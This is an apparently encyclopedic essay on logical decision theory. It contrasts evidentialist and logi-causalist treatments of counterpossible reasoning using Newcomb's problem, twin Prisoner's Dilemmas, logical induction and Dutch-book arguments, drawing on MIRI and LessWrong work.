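# Logi-causalism and evidentialism: can one logical statement cause another in counterfactual reasoning?

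## Why a deterministic agent needs logical counterfactuals

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it cares about outcomes but cannot be sure what each option will lead to. Logi-causalism and evidentialism, as the terms are used here, are two positions in a fairly young branch of the field that treats the agent as an algorithm, a fixed computation that takes in a situation and outputs a choice. Such a computation has only one output for a given input, but to compare its options, the agent has to consider what would follow from outputs it will never give. Evidentialists treat the supposed output as evidence and ask what else it makes likely. Logi-causalists treat the output as if it were set from outside and count only what setting it would cause, including other logical facts. Most of the debate has taken place since about 2009 on the forum LessWrong and in papers from the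 Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley, though it draws heavily on a much older philosophical debate over evidential and causal decision theory.

### Two copies of one program

Two computers in separate rooms run the same program, which is about to play a Prisoner's Dilemma against itself. Each copy must output "cooperate" or "defect". Both score higher if both cooperate than if both defect, but each scores higher by defecting, whatever the other does. The program contains no randomness, the copies don't communicate, and each knows that the other runs the same code on the same input. To choose, each copy works out what would happen if it output "cooperate" and what would happen if it output "defect".

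A deterministic program choosing between cooperating and defecting has to suppose that it outputs each, but one of these suppositions is impossible. If the program will in fact defect, then "this program outputs 'cooperate'" is false in the way a wrong sum is. Unlike yesterday's weather, the output of this code on this input could not have been different. *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* (Soares and Fallenstein) starts from the same puzzle. A deterministic procedure in a deterministic environment will select exactly one action, so the question of what "would happen" if it selected another seems ill-defined, yet the procedure has to answer that question to select anything.

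A logical counterfactual is a claim about what would be the case if some logical or mathematical statement were true, whether or not the statement is true. If the statement is impossible, the claim is also a counterpossible. The agent cannot skip the counterpossible and consider only the other option, because it does not know which is which until it has chosen, and it chooses by comparing the two.

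A stray particle could flip a bit in the left-hand machine and make it print "cooperate" without changing the program, so we can suppose this without using a counterpossible. But the right-hand machine would still defect, so this supposition is about what one piece of hardware does, not what the program outputs. Causal decision theory in its usual form makes the same kind of supposition when it changes one player's action and holds the other's fixed. Soares and Fallenstein object that the two actions are logically connected, so one copy cannot cooperate while the other defects, and that we should therefore vary the algorithm's output instead of the hardware's. Anyone who accepts this objection has to reason about counterpossibles.

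### Conditioning and intervening

Nearly everyone in this debate agrees that the agent should pick the option with the highest expected utility. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the traditional way to calculate it, which is to multiply the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and add the results. The disagreement is over which probabilities to use. They have to depend on the option, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Causal Decision Theory* traces the disagreement to the kind of dependence, which causal decision theory takes to be causal and not just evidential.

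A barometer shows the difference. Suppose the air pressure drops on one day in five. A storm follows on 90% of those days and on 15% of the others, so 30% of all days have storms. The needle of an accurate barometer falls exactly when the pressure does. A farmer with dry fields assigns a utility of 10 to a storm and 0 to a dry day.

The conditional probability of a storm given that the needle is down, written P(storm | needle down), is the share of needle-down days on which a storm comes, which is 0.9. So if the farmer sees the needle down, expected utility is 9. The computer scientist Judea Pearl's do-operator represents a different case, in which the farmer opens the barometer and pushes the needle down. In a graph of the situation, one arrow runs from pressure to needle and another from pressure to storm. The operation do(needle down) deletes the arrow into the needle, sets the needle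 to "down", and leaves everything else alone. The pressure keeps its ordinary chance of being low, so the probability of a storm is 0.3 and expected utility is 3. The results differ because conditioning lets information run backwards along the arrow, from the needle to the pressure and on to the storm, while intervening lets it run only forwards.

None of this refutes evidentialism. A sensible farmer knows that pushing the needle down is not evidence about the pressure, so conditioning on the push also gives 0.3. The two methods give different answers only when the choice itself is evidence about something it does not cause. Much of the older debate is about whether a clear-headed agent ever faces such a case.

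Like the needle and the storm, the outputs of the two copies of the program have a common source, and neither causes the other. Oddly, that source is the computation the agent is still carrying out. A logi-causalist gives the computation its own node in the graph and intervenes there, so the intervention affects both machines. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call the relation between two processes that compute the same function "subjunctive dependence".

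### Not knowing what logic has already settled

Ordinary probability theory assigns probability 1 to every logical truth and 0 to every logical falsehood, but real reasoners are often unsure which statements are which. Logical uncertainty means having a credence strictly between 0 and 1 in a statement that logic already settles. Suppose someone wants to know whether 1,003 is prime. It is odd, its digits do not add up to a multiple of 3, and it does not end in 5. A little over half of the numbers of that size that pass these tests are prime, so a credence slightly above one half is reasonable. Once the reasoner finds that 7, 11 and 13 do not divide it, the credence should rise to about three quarters. Dividing by 17 then gives exactly 59, so the credence drops to zero. The credence changed only because the reasoner did more of the calculation, since 1,003 was composite all along.

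An agent that has not finished deliberating is uncertain about its own output, and evidentialism depends on that uncertainty. The chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* states the evidential formula, which goes back to the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, only for propositions to which the agent gives a credence above zero, because a probability conditional on a zero-probability proposition is undefined. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, turn this into an objection. Given a sufficiently accurate description of a deterministic world, "the agent takes action *a*" has probability zero for every action except the one it will take, so the evidential formula cannot compare the actions. They grant that reintroducing some uncertainty about the agent's action partly helps, but find this unsatisfactory. Their complaint seems to me weaker than they make it for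 an agent that has not worked out its own output, since that agent is already uncertain and nobody needs to add the uncertainty by hand.

The do-operator can set a node to a value it never in fact takes, because a causal graph includes a rule for how each node responds to the nodes above it, and the rule covers such values. Experience supplies these rules for barometers and storms, but it is much less clear what would supply them for logical facts. Soares and Fallenstein ask how a change to one algorithm's node should affect the nodes of other algorithms that correlate with it without referring to it, and they have no answer.

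### Why the standard account of counterfactuals gives no guidance

The standard philosophical account of "if A were the case, C would be the case", written A □→ C, comes from Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis. On this account, the counterfactual is true if C is true in the nearest possible worlds where A is true, meaning those that otherwise differ as little as possible from the actual world. "If I had dropped the glass, it would have broken" is true because the glass breaks in the nearest worlds where I drop it. If A is impossible, there are no such worlds, and the account makes the counterfactual vacuously true, whatever C is.

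The convention is harmless for most purposes, but an agent that used it to make decisions would choose absurdly. In the game that Soares and Fallenstein use, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets 0. Suppose the program is certain it will defect, and it scores each option by multiplying each payoff by the probability of "if I took this option, I would get this payoff" and adding the results. Defecting scores 1, the payoff it will really get. Cooperating is impossible, so the counterfactual is true for all four payoffs, even the lone defector's 3, and cooperating scores 3 + 2 + 1 + 0 = 6. Cooperation wins because the rule favours whichever option the agent is certain it will not take. If the program were certain of cooperating, defecting would score 6 and cooperating 2.

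A formal proposal described by Soares and Fallenstein has a milder version of this fault. Their algorithm goes through the outcomes from best to worst and picks the first action for which it can prove "if the agent takes this action, this outcome follows". The "if" is plain logical implication, and a false statement implies everything. They apply the algorithm to an agent that always outputs Low, in an environment that pays 3 for High, 2 for Med and 1 for Low. Because it is provable that this agent does not output Med, it is also provable that if it outputs Med, the payoff is 3. If the algorithm checks Med before High, it therefore names Med as the best action. For technical reasons, the problem goes away when the algorithm analyses itself, but they still find the failure troubling.

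Ordinary judgement distinguishes between counterpossibles. Soares and Fallenstein's example is P = NP, the conjecture (which most computer scientists disbelieve) that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. If it were true, the cryptography that protects the Internet would fail. That claim seems right, and would still seem right after a proof that P does not equal NP, whereas "if P equalled NP, the Moon would be cheese" would not seem right. Adding impossible worlds to the standard account might capture the difference, but we would then have to say which impossible world is nearest to ours, which raises the original question again.

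### Garrabrant's three choices

This problem is easy to confuse with two others. Scott Garrabrant, then a researcher at MIRI, separated the three in a conversation with colleagues and with staff of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, published as the *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*. He pictured eight decision theories as the corners of a cube, with one choice along each axis.

One choice is whether the agent evaluates an option with conditionals, by conditioning on it, or with counterfactuals, by applying something like the do-operator.

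Another axis runs from updateful to updateless. An updateful agent uses everything it has observed. An updateless agent picks the policy (a plan for what to do on each possible observation) that looked best before it observed anything, and keeps to it. Abram Demski, also of MIRI, uses counterfactual mugging to tell them apart. A reliable predictor tosses a coin. On tails, it asks the agent for $100. On heads, it pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. An agent that has already seen tails gains nothing by paying, but before the toss, the policy of paying was worth $4,950 on average.

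The remaining axis is whether the agent is a particular physical object or an algorithm that may be running in several places. Demski would divide this further, so that an agent may regard itself as a single instance, as all its instances at once, or as its policy. He points out that nobody can change their whole algorithm, so it makes more sense to evaluate policies.

Evidentialists and logi-causalists both take the agent to be an algorithm, but they disagree about conditionals and counterfactuals. Garrabrant was not sure that this shared assumption leaves a real dispute, and suggested that perhaps the question "doesn't really make sense once you identify with your algorithm correctly".

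Holding the last axis fixed matters more than it may seem. Yudkowsky and Soares introduced functional decision theory (FDT) in 2017, and they count it in the theory's favour that it cooperates with a twin in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where causal decision theory defects. Kollin (2022), in *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners’ Dilemma*, observes that a causal decision theorist could get the same result by declaring that any perfect physical copy of oneself is oneself. That would be a weak argument for causal decision theory, because if the two rooms differed slightly in colour, the copies would no longer be physically identical and the agent would defect.

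Later that month Kollin extended the point with an invented "genetic decision theory", on which an agent simply is its genes. Identical twins then count as one agent, they cooperate, and the theory appears to outperform its rivals. This apparent advantage comes entirely from the choice of who counts as "you". Some readers replied that the genetic picture is false, because identical twins predictably make different choices. Kollin agreed, and took the objection to support his argument that one should first judge pictures of the agent by their accuracy, and only then compare decision theories within whichever picture holds up. This seems right, and it means that comparing FDT with old-fashioned evidential decision theory settles little here, because the two differ in more than one way.

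### The two formulas

Once both sides take the agent to be an algorithm, and both are updateless, a single expression separates them. Kollin's post defines updateless (logically) causal decision theory, UCDT, and updateless evidential decision theory, UEDT, as follows:

```
UCDT(s) = argmax    Σ    U(o) · P( ⌜UCDT(s) = π⌝ □→ o )
           π∈Π     o∈O

UEDT(s) = argmax    Σ    U(o) · P( o | ⌜UEDT(s) = π⌝ )
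           π∈Π     o∈O
```

Here *s* is the situation in which the agent decides, π is a policy, and Π is the set of policies open to the agent. O is the set of all outcomes, and U(*o*) is the utility of outcome *o*. P is the agent's probability before its observations, which has to allow for logical uncertainty. Σ sums over all outcomes, and argmax picks the policy with the largest sum. The corner brackets turn what they enclose into a statement the agent can reason about, in this case that its own algorithm outputs π in situation *s*.

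The last factor in UEDT is the probability of the outcome given that statement, as with the farmer who looks at the needle. In UCDT it is the probability that the outcome would come about if the statement were true. The arrow □→ cannot have its standard meaning, for the reasons above. The blog post *Sobel's strictly causal decision theory* sets out an older formula of the same shape, in which the arrow means that the outcome either already holds and would still hold if the agent took the option, or would come about as a causal consequence of it. UCDT needs a logical counterpart of this causal meaning. Kollin applies the do-operator to a graph in which the algorithm's output is a node, and admits to not firmly understanding what causation between logical statements is.

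Each formula mentions the theory it defines. This is possible, despite the apparent circularity, because programs can refer to their own code. Soares and Fallenstein use Kleene's second recursion theorem, a standard result in computability theory, to show that their proof-searching algorithm can search for proofs about itself.

For the two identical programs, both formulas lead to cooperation because the same statement describes both programs' outputs. The formulas can lead to different choices when the programs differ.

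### Where the words come from

The split predates the terms now used for it. Wei Dai, who proposed updateless decision theory in 2009, preferred conditioning under logical uncertainty to interventions on a graph. In the MIRI/OP exchange, Soares recalls that this was one reason FDT got a separate name and, as far as he remembers, one reason Dai declined to co-author the FDT paper. He also says he tried to keep the paper's formalism general enough to allow for Dai's approach. Rob Bensinger, another participant, says that FDT was meant to be agnostic between conditionals and counterfactuals, and that the paper used counterfactuals because they were easier to explain. Many readers nonetheless took "FDT" to mean the counterfactual version, and Kollin's title uses it that way.

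"Logi-causalist" appears in that post, dated 15 September 2022, along with "logi-causes" and "logi-causal effect". No earlier use is known, though the word may well have been used in conversation before then. *Operationalizing FDT* (2026) drops the hyphen and writes "logicausal", chiefly to describe graphs whose nodes are logical facts. The adjective does not always indicate a logi-causalist position there, since *Operationalizing FDT* classes "logicausal un-updating" as a variant of evidential decision theory. Under this option, the agent forgets what it has observed downstream of its choice and then conditions without cutting any arrows.

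## The evidentialist position: condition on the statement about one's own output

Evidentialists hold that supposing an action is the same kind of reasoning as learning a fact. If someone reliable told an agent "your algorithm outputs *a* in this situation", the agent would add the statement to what it knows and adjust its other beliefs to fit. An evidentialist agent does the same hypothetically for each option, then picks the one with the best expected outcome. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski calls this view the inferential theory of counterfactuals and regards it as the core intuition behind evidential decision theory. He thinks it is probably wrong, because agents that follow it fail a puzzle called Troll Bridge.

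The inferential theory turns almost any account of belief into a decision rule. A Bayesian agent conditions on the statement about its output. An agent that believes only what it can prove adds the statement to its axioms and looks for the best payoff it can then prove. The second agent cannot use a connection that is merely likely, which is a good reason to use probabilities.

Dai explained in a discussion on LessWrong why the statement should be about an algorithm. An agent that conditions on "I make this decision" has to know what "I" refers to, and he expected all kinds of problems from building "I" into the agent as a primitive. "Source code X outputs Y" avoids the word "I". But it is a logical statement, so to condition on it the agent needs probabilities that reflect logical uncertainty.

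### A market in unproved sentences

Dai at first assumed the agent had those probabilities. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, the post that introduced updateless decision theory, he gave the agent a "mathematical intuition subroutine" that supplies them, and left how it works as an open problem. *Logical Induction* (2016), by Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI, offers a detailed solution.

Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, explain the idea with a stock market. Every sentence of a formal language has a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner's beliefs are the day's prices, so a price of 50 cents is a credence of 50%, and the reasoner must buy or sell at that price. The traders are computer programs that look for mispriced shares. Roughly, the reasoner counts as a logical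 inductor if no trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited sum. The traders must run in polynomial time, so their computing time can't grow exponentially as the days pass.

Among the decimal digits of π checked so far, about one in ten is a 7. If the market kept pricing sentences of the form "the *n*th decimal digit of π is 7" at 5 cents for digits that nobody has computed yet, a trader could buy a share of each and make about 5 cents a share, on average, indefinitely. So the prices have to approach 10 cents, even though no proof has settled any of these digits. This is what Garrabrant and colleagues mean when they write that logical inductors outpace the deductive process that supplies them with proofs.

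The construction in *Logical Induction* starts from the fact that any single trader makes no trades at certain prices, because its strategy treats those prices as correct. The algorithm lists all the traders and merges their orders into a single "supertrader", which includes more traders each day. It then sets prices that the supertrader can't exploit.

An evidentialist also needs conditional prices. Intuitively, as Demski puts it, a bet on B given A pays out if both are true, and the seller refunds it if A is false. Suppose the bet costs *q* and pays $1. The buyer could get exactly the same results from ordinary shares, by buying one share of "A and B" and *q* shares of "not A". If A and B are both true, the first share pays $1. If A is true and B is false, nothing pays. If A is false, the other shares pay back *q*. Since the two purchases have the same results, they should cost the same:

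```
q = P(A and B) + q · (1 − P(A))

q = P(A and B) / P(A)
```

This is the usual ratio formula for conditional probability. Once the market has a proof that A implies B, a share of "A and not B" is worthless, so the conditional price *q* rises to $1.

### A worked example

Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969, is the standard test case for this debate. A transparent box contains $1, and an opaque box contains either $10 or nothing (Nozick's sums were larger). The agent may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. A predictor has already put the $10 in the opaque box if and only if it predicted that the agent would take that box alone.

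Suppose both the agent and the predictor are deterministic programs, and the predictor looks only at who wrote the agent. Then "my algorithm outputs 'one box'" and "the predictor outputs 'one box'" are both logical statements, and the agent has worked out neither. Its credences might be as follows:

| | Predictor outputs "one box" | Predictor outputs "two boxes" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| My algorithm outputs "one box" | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.40 |
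| My algorithm outputs "two boxes" | 0.12 | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| Total | 0.48 | 0.52 | 1 |

An evidentialist works along the rows. The opaque box is full with probability 0.36/0.40, or 0.9, given that the algorithm outputs "one box", so taking it alone is worth $9. The probability is 0.12/0.60, or 0.2, given that it outputs "two boxes", so taking both is worth $1 plus $2, or $3, and the evidentialist takes one box.

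An agent that holds the prediction fixed while varying its own output uses the same probability, 0.48, for both options. It values taking one box at $4.80 and taking both at $5.80, so it takes both. Standard causal decision theorists reason this way. A logi-causalist would agree here if she judged that the agent's output doesn't affect a prediction based on who wrote the agent.

The table doesn't record whether the output influences the prediction, the prediction influences the output, or the programmer's habits cause both, and the evidentialist doesn't need to know. But she does need to know how well the agent can predict itself. In the *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, Demski argues that an evidential agent takes one box in the long run only if the predictor knows the agent's action better than the agent does. Otherwise the agent's self-knowledge screens off the prediction, and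 the agent learns to take both boxes. He therefore thinks evidential and causal agents disagree less often than people suppose.

### What conditioning makes unnecessary

Dai's post shows that a decision theory can use correlations between programs without a causal graph. Suppose the agent's decision algorithm is S, and another program in the world, S′, always gives the same output as S without calling it, or always returns the first bit of S's output. In either case, the agent can suppose an output for S and use what this implies about S′ without deciding which of the two is causally upstream.

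He treats counterfactual mugging the same way. The agent asks only how much more likely the predictor is to expect payment if the agent outputs "pay", not whether the output causes that expectation. Since the prize is a hundred times the payment, paying is worthwhile if this probability rises by more than one percentage point.

The wording of *Towards a New Decision Theory* is not purely evidential. Dai writes about the "consequences" of an output and how the choice must "affect" other programs. His formula simply assigns a probability distribution to each possible output. But when another LessWrong user later suggested maximising expected utility under a conditional distribution, Dai replied that he had done exactly that in his first post.

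Yudkowsky objected, in an exchange with Dai, that conditioning allows too many inferences. An agent that supposes it picks option X can infer that X scored higher than option Y, since it always picks the option with the highest score. That doesn't look like a consequence of picking X, and Yudkowsky wanted to block the inference by surgery on a causal graph. Dai wanted to keep it because, if a very similar agent faces the same choice, supposing that X scored higher lets the first agent predict that the second will also pick X. After making the prediction, the first agent drops the supposition and calculates the utility of the predicted events, so it never comes to believe that X is best merely by supposing it. Yudkowsky conceded that a non-causal formalism for logical uncertainty would be very interesting if Dai could find one, and logical induction is at least a candidate.

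Conditional bets also have the advantage that experience can settle them. Demski imagines an agent that repeatedly faces Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor and believes that its choice makes no difference to the contents of the opaque box. When it takes one box and finds $10, it concludes that two boxes would have brought $11. When it takes both and gets $1, it concludes that one box would have brought nothing. Neither conclusion is tested, because each is about the option the agent didn't take. If the agent takes one box, somebody who had bet that two boxes would bring only $1 would probably never get the stake back, whereas a conditional bet would be refunded.

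Demski presents this as something still to verify. He also reports that Sam Eisenstat, a fellow researcher, defended the agent's beliefs by suggesting that the agent might think the predictor rewards one-boxing only when it is done as an experiment. No experiment could refute that belief. The example seems to show that the agent can't unlearn the belief, rather than that the belief is irrational.

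Garrabrant favours the evidential view more strongly than Demski does. He says in the exchange that it is obviously correct as philosophy, in the way Bayesianism is, and that causal decision theory is "an uglier thing that gets the same answer in ideal conditions". Part of his reason is the "tickle defence". An ideal Bayesian knows the beliefs and urges that lead to its choice, so the choice gives it no further evidence about what caused them.

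His reservation is that no real agent is an ideal reasoner. An embedded agent, one that is part of the world it reasons about, always has somewhat odd beliefs, and pretending to be ideal can lead to catastrophe. He thinks causal decision theory is closer to having the right structure for coping with such beliefs. Demski hopes better concepts of rationality will resolve the tension. A logical inductor has provable guarantees, and a large but finite computer could run it. The relevant ideal must be something like a logical inductor, since a logically omniscient reasoner couldn't use the evidential formula.

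### Selling boxes to a causal decision theorist

A more practical argument for the evidentialist's numbers is that agents who use other numbers can be vulnerable to a Dutch book, a set of bets that they accept one by one but that together lose money whatever happens. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) constructs one against causal decision theory in its usual form.

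A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may take one or neither. Yesterday she put $3 in each box that she predicted he wouldn't take, and her predictions are right 75% of the time. Whichever box he takes has a 25% chance of containing $3, so an evidentialist buys neither, because the expected value of 75 cents is less than the price.

A causal decision theorist treats the contents as fixed. At least one box must be full, since the seller can't have predicted that he would take both. His probabilities that each box is full therefore add up to at least 1, so at least one of them is a half or more. He values that box at $1.50 or more, so he buys it and loses 25 cents on average.

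To make the loss certain, the seller visits him on Monday, the day before the sale, and offers to cancel it for 20 cents. On Monday he judges Tuesday's purchase as an outsider would and expects it to lose him 25 cents on average, so he pays. He could have kept the 20 cents by refusing both Monday's offer and Tuesday's.

This last point makes the case stronger than a similar one by the philosopher Arif Ahmed, which Wolfgang Schwarz discusses. In Ahmed's case, an agent who presses a button and then accepts a bet is certain to lose 50 cents. If he doesn't press it, he gains 50 cents or loses $1.50, depending on what a predictor expected. A causal decision theorist who thinks the predictor probably expected him to press will press. That guarantees a loss, but it isn't obviously foolish, because he might lose $1.50 by not pressing.

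A causal decision theorist might reply that nobody could predict him well enough. Oesterheld and Conitzer answer that any accuracy above 50% is enough if the seller adjusts the prize. At 55%, for example, she could set the prize at $2.10. He would value one of the boxes at $1.05 or more, but the box he bought would be worth about 95 cents on average. He could make himself unpredictable by tossing a coin, but she could empty the boxes if she saw him do it.

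He might instead say that changing one's mind over time is not in itself a fault. In Newcomb's problem, a causal decision theorist would pay to commit himself to one-boxing before the predictor has observed him, but afterwards he takes both boxes. Oesterheld and Conitzer accept that this is defensible because he has lost his influence over the opaque box by then, but there is no comparable change between Monday and Tuesday.

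They are less successful in ruling out repairs to the theory. If on Tuesday the buyer follows the plan he would have chosen on Monday, he saves the 20 cents, but he still buys a box when there is no Monday offer. If he uses several probability distributions and judges each box by the one that gives it the lowest expected value, he buys nothing with or without the Monday offer, and he still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem. They discuss this second repair but don't refute it.

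Logi-causalists can avoid the loss more easily. If the seller's prediction is an effect of the buyer's algorithm, the buyer can't hold it fixed while varying his choice. He then declines both boxes for much the same reason as the evidentialist. Oesterheld and Conitzer count the theory that Ben Levinstein and Soares defend among those that avoid the loss. Oesterheld and Conitzer's case is therefore evidence against holding predictions fixed, but not against counterfactuals in general.

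### Demski's Dutch book

Demski intends his argument to cover every theory that evaluates actions by counterfactuals, including logical counterfactuals. He published an early version in *Dutch-Booking CDT* and a revised one in October 2020. The revised version requires only that the agent's counterfactual expectation for some action differ from its conditional expectation.

In the earlier Newcomb table, the agent that holds the prediction fixed has a counterfactual expectation of $4.80 for taking one box and a conditional expectation of $9. Shortly before the choice, a bookie offers it a bet for $1. If the agent takes one box, the bet pays the amount in the box minus $4.80, so the agent receives $5.20 if the box is full and pays $4.80 if it is empty. If the agent takes both boxes, the bet pays nothing.

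The agent hasn't chosen yet, so it treats its own output like any other unknown fact and uses the table. The bet is worth 0.36 × $5.20 − 0.04 × $4.80 = $1.68, so the agent pays the dollar.

At the moment of choice, the bookie offers to buy the bet back for 50 cents. Keeping or selling the bet is now part of the decision, so the agent evaluates it with its counterfactuals. Supposing that it takes one box, it gives the box a 48% chance of being full, so the bet's expected value is 0.48 × $5.20 − 0.52 × $4.80 = $0. Supposing that it takes both, the bet is void and also worth nothing. The agent therefore sells, and has lost 50 cents overall, whichever boxes it takes and whatever they contain.

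If the conditional expectation were the lower of the two, the bookie would reverse the bet. An evidentialist is safe because, at the moment of choice, she still values the bet at $4.20 supposing she takes one box. So she won't sell it for 50 cents if she means to take one box.

Demski assumes that the agent gives the action a positive probability, and that the bets don't affect anything else. An agent would refuse a bet if its counterfactuals implied that accepting it would bring disaster. The bet also must not tempt the agent into taking one box in order to collect. Demski suggests scaling the bets down to a thousandth of their size to avoid this, but concedes that the suggestion isn't fully convincing. Ordinary Dutch book arguments also treat the bets as independent of everything else, but their bets are not usually about what the agent will do.

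The bookie uses only the agent's two expectations and its probability of taking one box, all of which the agent knows, and he makes the same offers whatever the agent is going to do. The agent doesn't learn anything between the offers that would justify changing its mind. Even if it did, Demski argues, it shouldn't buy something that it will want to sell at a loss whatever it learns.

The assumption of positive probability is harder to defend. An agent that compares $4.80 with $5.80 will take both boxes, and it can presumably work this out in advance, so it is unclear why it would give one-boxing a probability of 40%. If it is sure it won't one-box, it won't pay anything for the bet. Demski accepts that his argument then fails, but replies that realistic agents mostly don't know for certain what they will do, and that a logical inductor typically doesn't know in advance which action will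 come out best. He adds that a decision theory should give good advice even to agents who don't follow it, as causal decision theorists insist when they defend other thought experiments.

The source of the probability also matters. One critic considered an agent that explores by taking every action with some small probability, whatever it intends. This agent buys the bet because it may take one box by chance. When it later sells the bet as part of its intended action, it gives up something that was worthless in that case, and if it takes one box by chance, it may never make the sale. So it is not certain to lose. Demski answered that causal decision theory still recommends the losing trades to such an agent, which makes it a poor guide. This seems to shift the question from what the agent loses to what the theory advises, and the argument is more convincing when the uncertainty comes from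 unfinished reasoning.

Even then, the loss may be small, because it is proportional to the probability of the action, as Demski noted in *Dutch-Booking CDT*. If the agent in the example gave one-boxing a probability of 1% and kept the same conditional probabilities, the corresponding bet would be worth about 7 cents to it instead of $1.68. Traditionally, any certain loss counts as irrational, but the standard for logical inductors forbids only unlimited losses. By that standard, an agent could keep its unusual counterfactuals for some time if they concerned actions it was unlikely to take.

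The argument persuaded Eisenstat, who had favoured a much more permissive theory of counterfactuals. But it shows at most that counterfactual expectations should equal conditional ones. An agent could meet that requirement without calculating its counterfactual expectations from its conditional ones, and Demski himself prefers to keep the two separate. He has also suggested that causal theories could meet the requirement by counting logical correlations as causal. In the Newcomb example, this would mean accepting that the agent's output influences a prediction based only on who wrote the agent.

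## The logi-causalist position: one logical fact brings about another

Demski's suggestion that causal theories could count logical correlations as causal is close to what logi-causalists already believe. They hold that an agent's output can influence a prediction, even though nothing physical passes from one to the other. The clearest case is a predictor who runs the agent's code. A predictor who only looks up who wrote the agent is a harder case, because she may not calculate anything the agent calculates.

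### How literally to take "brings about"

Logi-causalism, taken literally, is the claim that one logical fact produces another, as a spark produces a fire. A weaker claim is that logical facts form a directed structure, in which some facts depend on others but not the reverse, and that an agent can intervene on one fact and trace what changes. An even weaker claim is that a graph with logical nodes is the right tool for making choices, whether or not the graph corresponds to anything.

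Nobody in the debate seems to claim that one logical fact literally produces another. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) write in *Functional Decision Theory* that a rational agent asks which output of her decision procedure "causes the best outcome", but they say they are agnostic about the metaphysical status of computations and logical objects, and that they posit such objects only to simplify the exposition. The agent they imagine knows that information can't travel back in time, and she doesn't think her act sends a signal to the earlier prediction.

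Soares and Yudkowsky come closer to claiming a directed structure, since their theory needs a graph of the world's logical and mathematical structure as well as its causal structure. In MIRI's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017), Soares says that an agent does better if its reasoning respects "the world's global logical structure", which suggests that there is a structure to get right or wrong. But he and Yudkowsky also compare the scenarios an agent builds from the graph to notes on scratch paper, and mention that some functional decision theorists don't fully endorse their graphs.

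The clearest supporter of a directed structure is Vivek Hebbar, who posted *Operationalizing FDT* on LessWrong on 13 March 2026. He thinks the intuition that some logical facts cause others is "pointing to something real". His notion of causation is fairly thin, however. He cares only about which facts are independent of each other once other facts are known, and he hopes to define logical causation from that.

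Others claim only that the graphs are useful. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) defines functional decision theory with what it calls logical-causal models, but says that nobody has formalised logical interventions well enough to explain how an agent could discover their effects. A blog post, *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory*, grants that the theory may have problems with its definitions and proposes well-defined variants that would serve the same purpose.

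An evidentialist objects to a graph when using it would make an agent disregard a correlation that the evidentialist would have used as evidence. She needn't object to a graph that is just a convenient way to store correlations.

### Calculators, colours and lesions

Yudkowsky and Soares explain their central idea with two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both adding 6,288 and 1,048. The calculators may differ in design, but anyone who sees one display 7,336 can be fairly sure that the other does too, though a cosmic ray might have disrupted one of them. When two physical systems compute the same function, Yudkowsky and Soares say that their behaviours "subjunctively depend" on that function.

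The displays would match even if humans had built one calculator and aliens on the other side of the universe, who discovered arithmetic for themselves, had built the other. Any two calculators on Earth share much of the history that produced them, which might seem to be an ordinary common cause of their agreement, but these two would share none. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore conclude that the relationship need not be causal.

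They contrast this with a calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo that both happen to be pink. If the owner of the Paris calculator had bought a green one, the Tokyo calculator would still be pink, so neither colour depends on the other.

In a third example, a scribe in Paris writes down whatever her calculator displays. What she writes depends causally on the display. It also depends subjunctively on the display, because she would have written something else if the display had been different. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore treat causal dependence as a special case of subjunctive dependence.

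The scribe doesn't fit their definition very well, because she copies the answer without doing the addition. But as with the calculators, a different output would have gone with a different result. Yudkowsky and Soares apply the same test to the colours, which is easy because somebody could have bought a green calculator. Nobody could have made 6,288 and 1,048 add up to anything else, so the examples make the idea clear without explaining how to reason about the logical cases.

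Logi-causalists and evidentialists also agree about the colours. Someone who knows that the match is a coincidence has no reason to infer one colour from the other, so an evidentialist ignores the match too. The two views disagree only when there is a reliable correlation that no shared calculation explains, and the traditional example is the smoking lesion. In an imaginary world, smoking is harmless, but a lesion makes people love smoking and gives 99% of those who have it lung cancer, compared with 1% of everyone else. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent, and not dying of cancer is worth $1,000,000.

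Yudkowsky and Soares say that a predictor models the agent's reasoning and a lesion doesn't, so the prediction depends on the output of the agent's decision function, while the cancer does not. An agent who follows their theory takes one box in Newcomb's problem and smokes in the smoking lesion problem. In support, they cite an earlier thought experiment of Yudkowsky's in which a causal decision theorist can bind herself in advance. She would gladly commit to one-boxing but would refuse to commit to not smoking, because that wouldn't improve her chances of survival.

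This is a good argument that the two problems differ, but a weaker one against evidentialism. By the tickle defence, an evidentialist who notices her own craving may as well smoke, and Yudkowsky and Soares accept this. They call the smoking lesion "badly confused", recommend that philosophers abandon it, and argue against evidentialism with other problems, including a form of blackmail.

### A node for the decision function

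The logi-causalist's method first appeared in timeless decision theory, which Yudkowsky set out in 2010. According to Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers*, the theory adds nodes for logical statements to an ordinary causal graph and then calculates counterfactuals by the usual rules. Functional decision theory uses the same method.

Yudkowsky and Soares apply it to a version of Newcomb's problem with $1,000 in the transparent box, $1,000,000 or nothing in the opaque box, and a predictor who is right 99% of the time. A causal decision theorist intervenes on the node for her physical act, which leaves the prediction unchanged, so she calculates that taking both boxes yields $1,000 more than taking only the opaque box.

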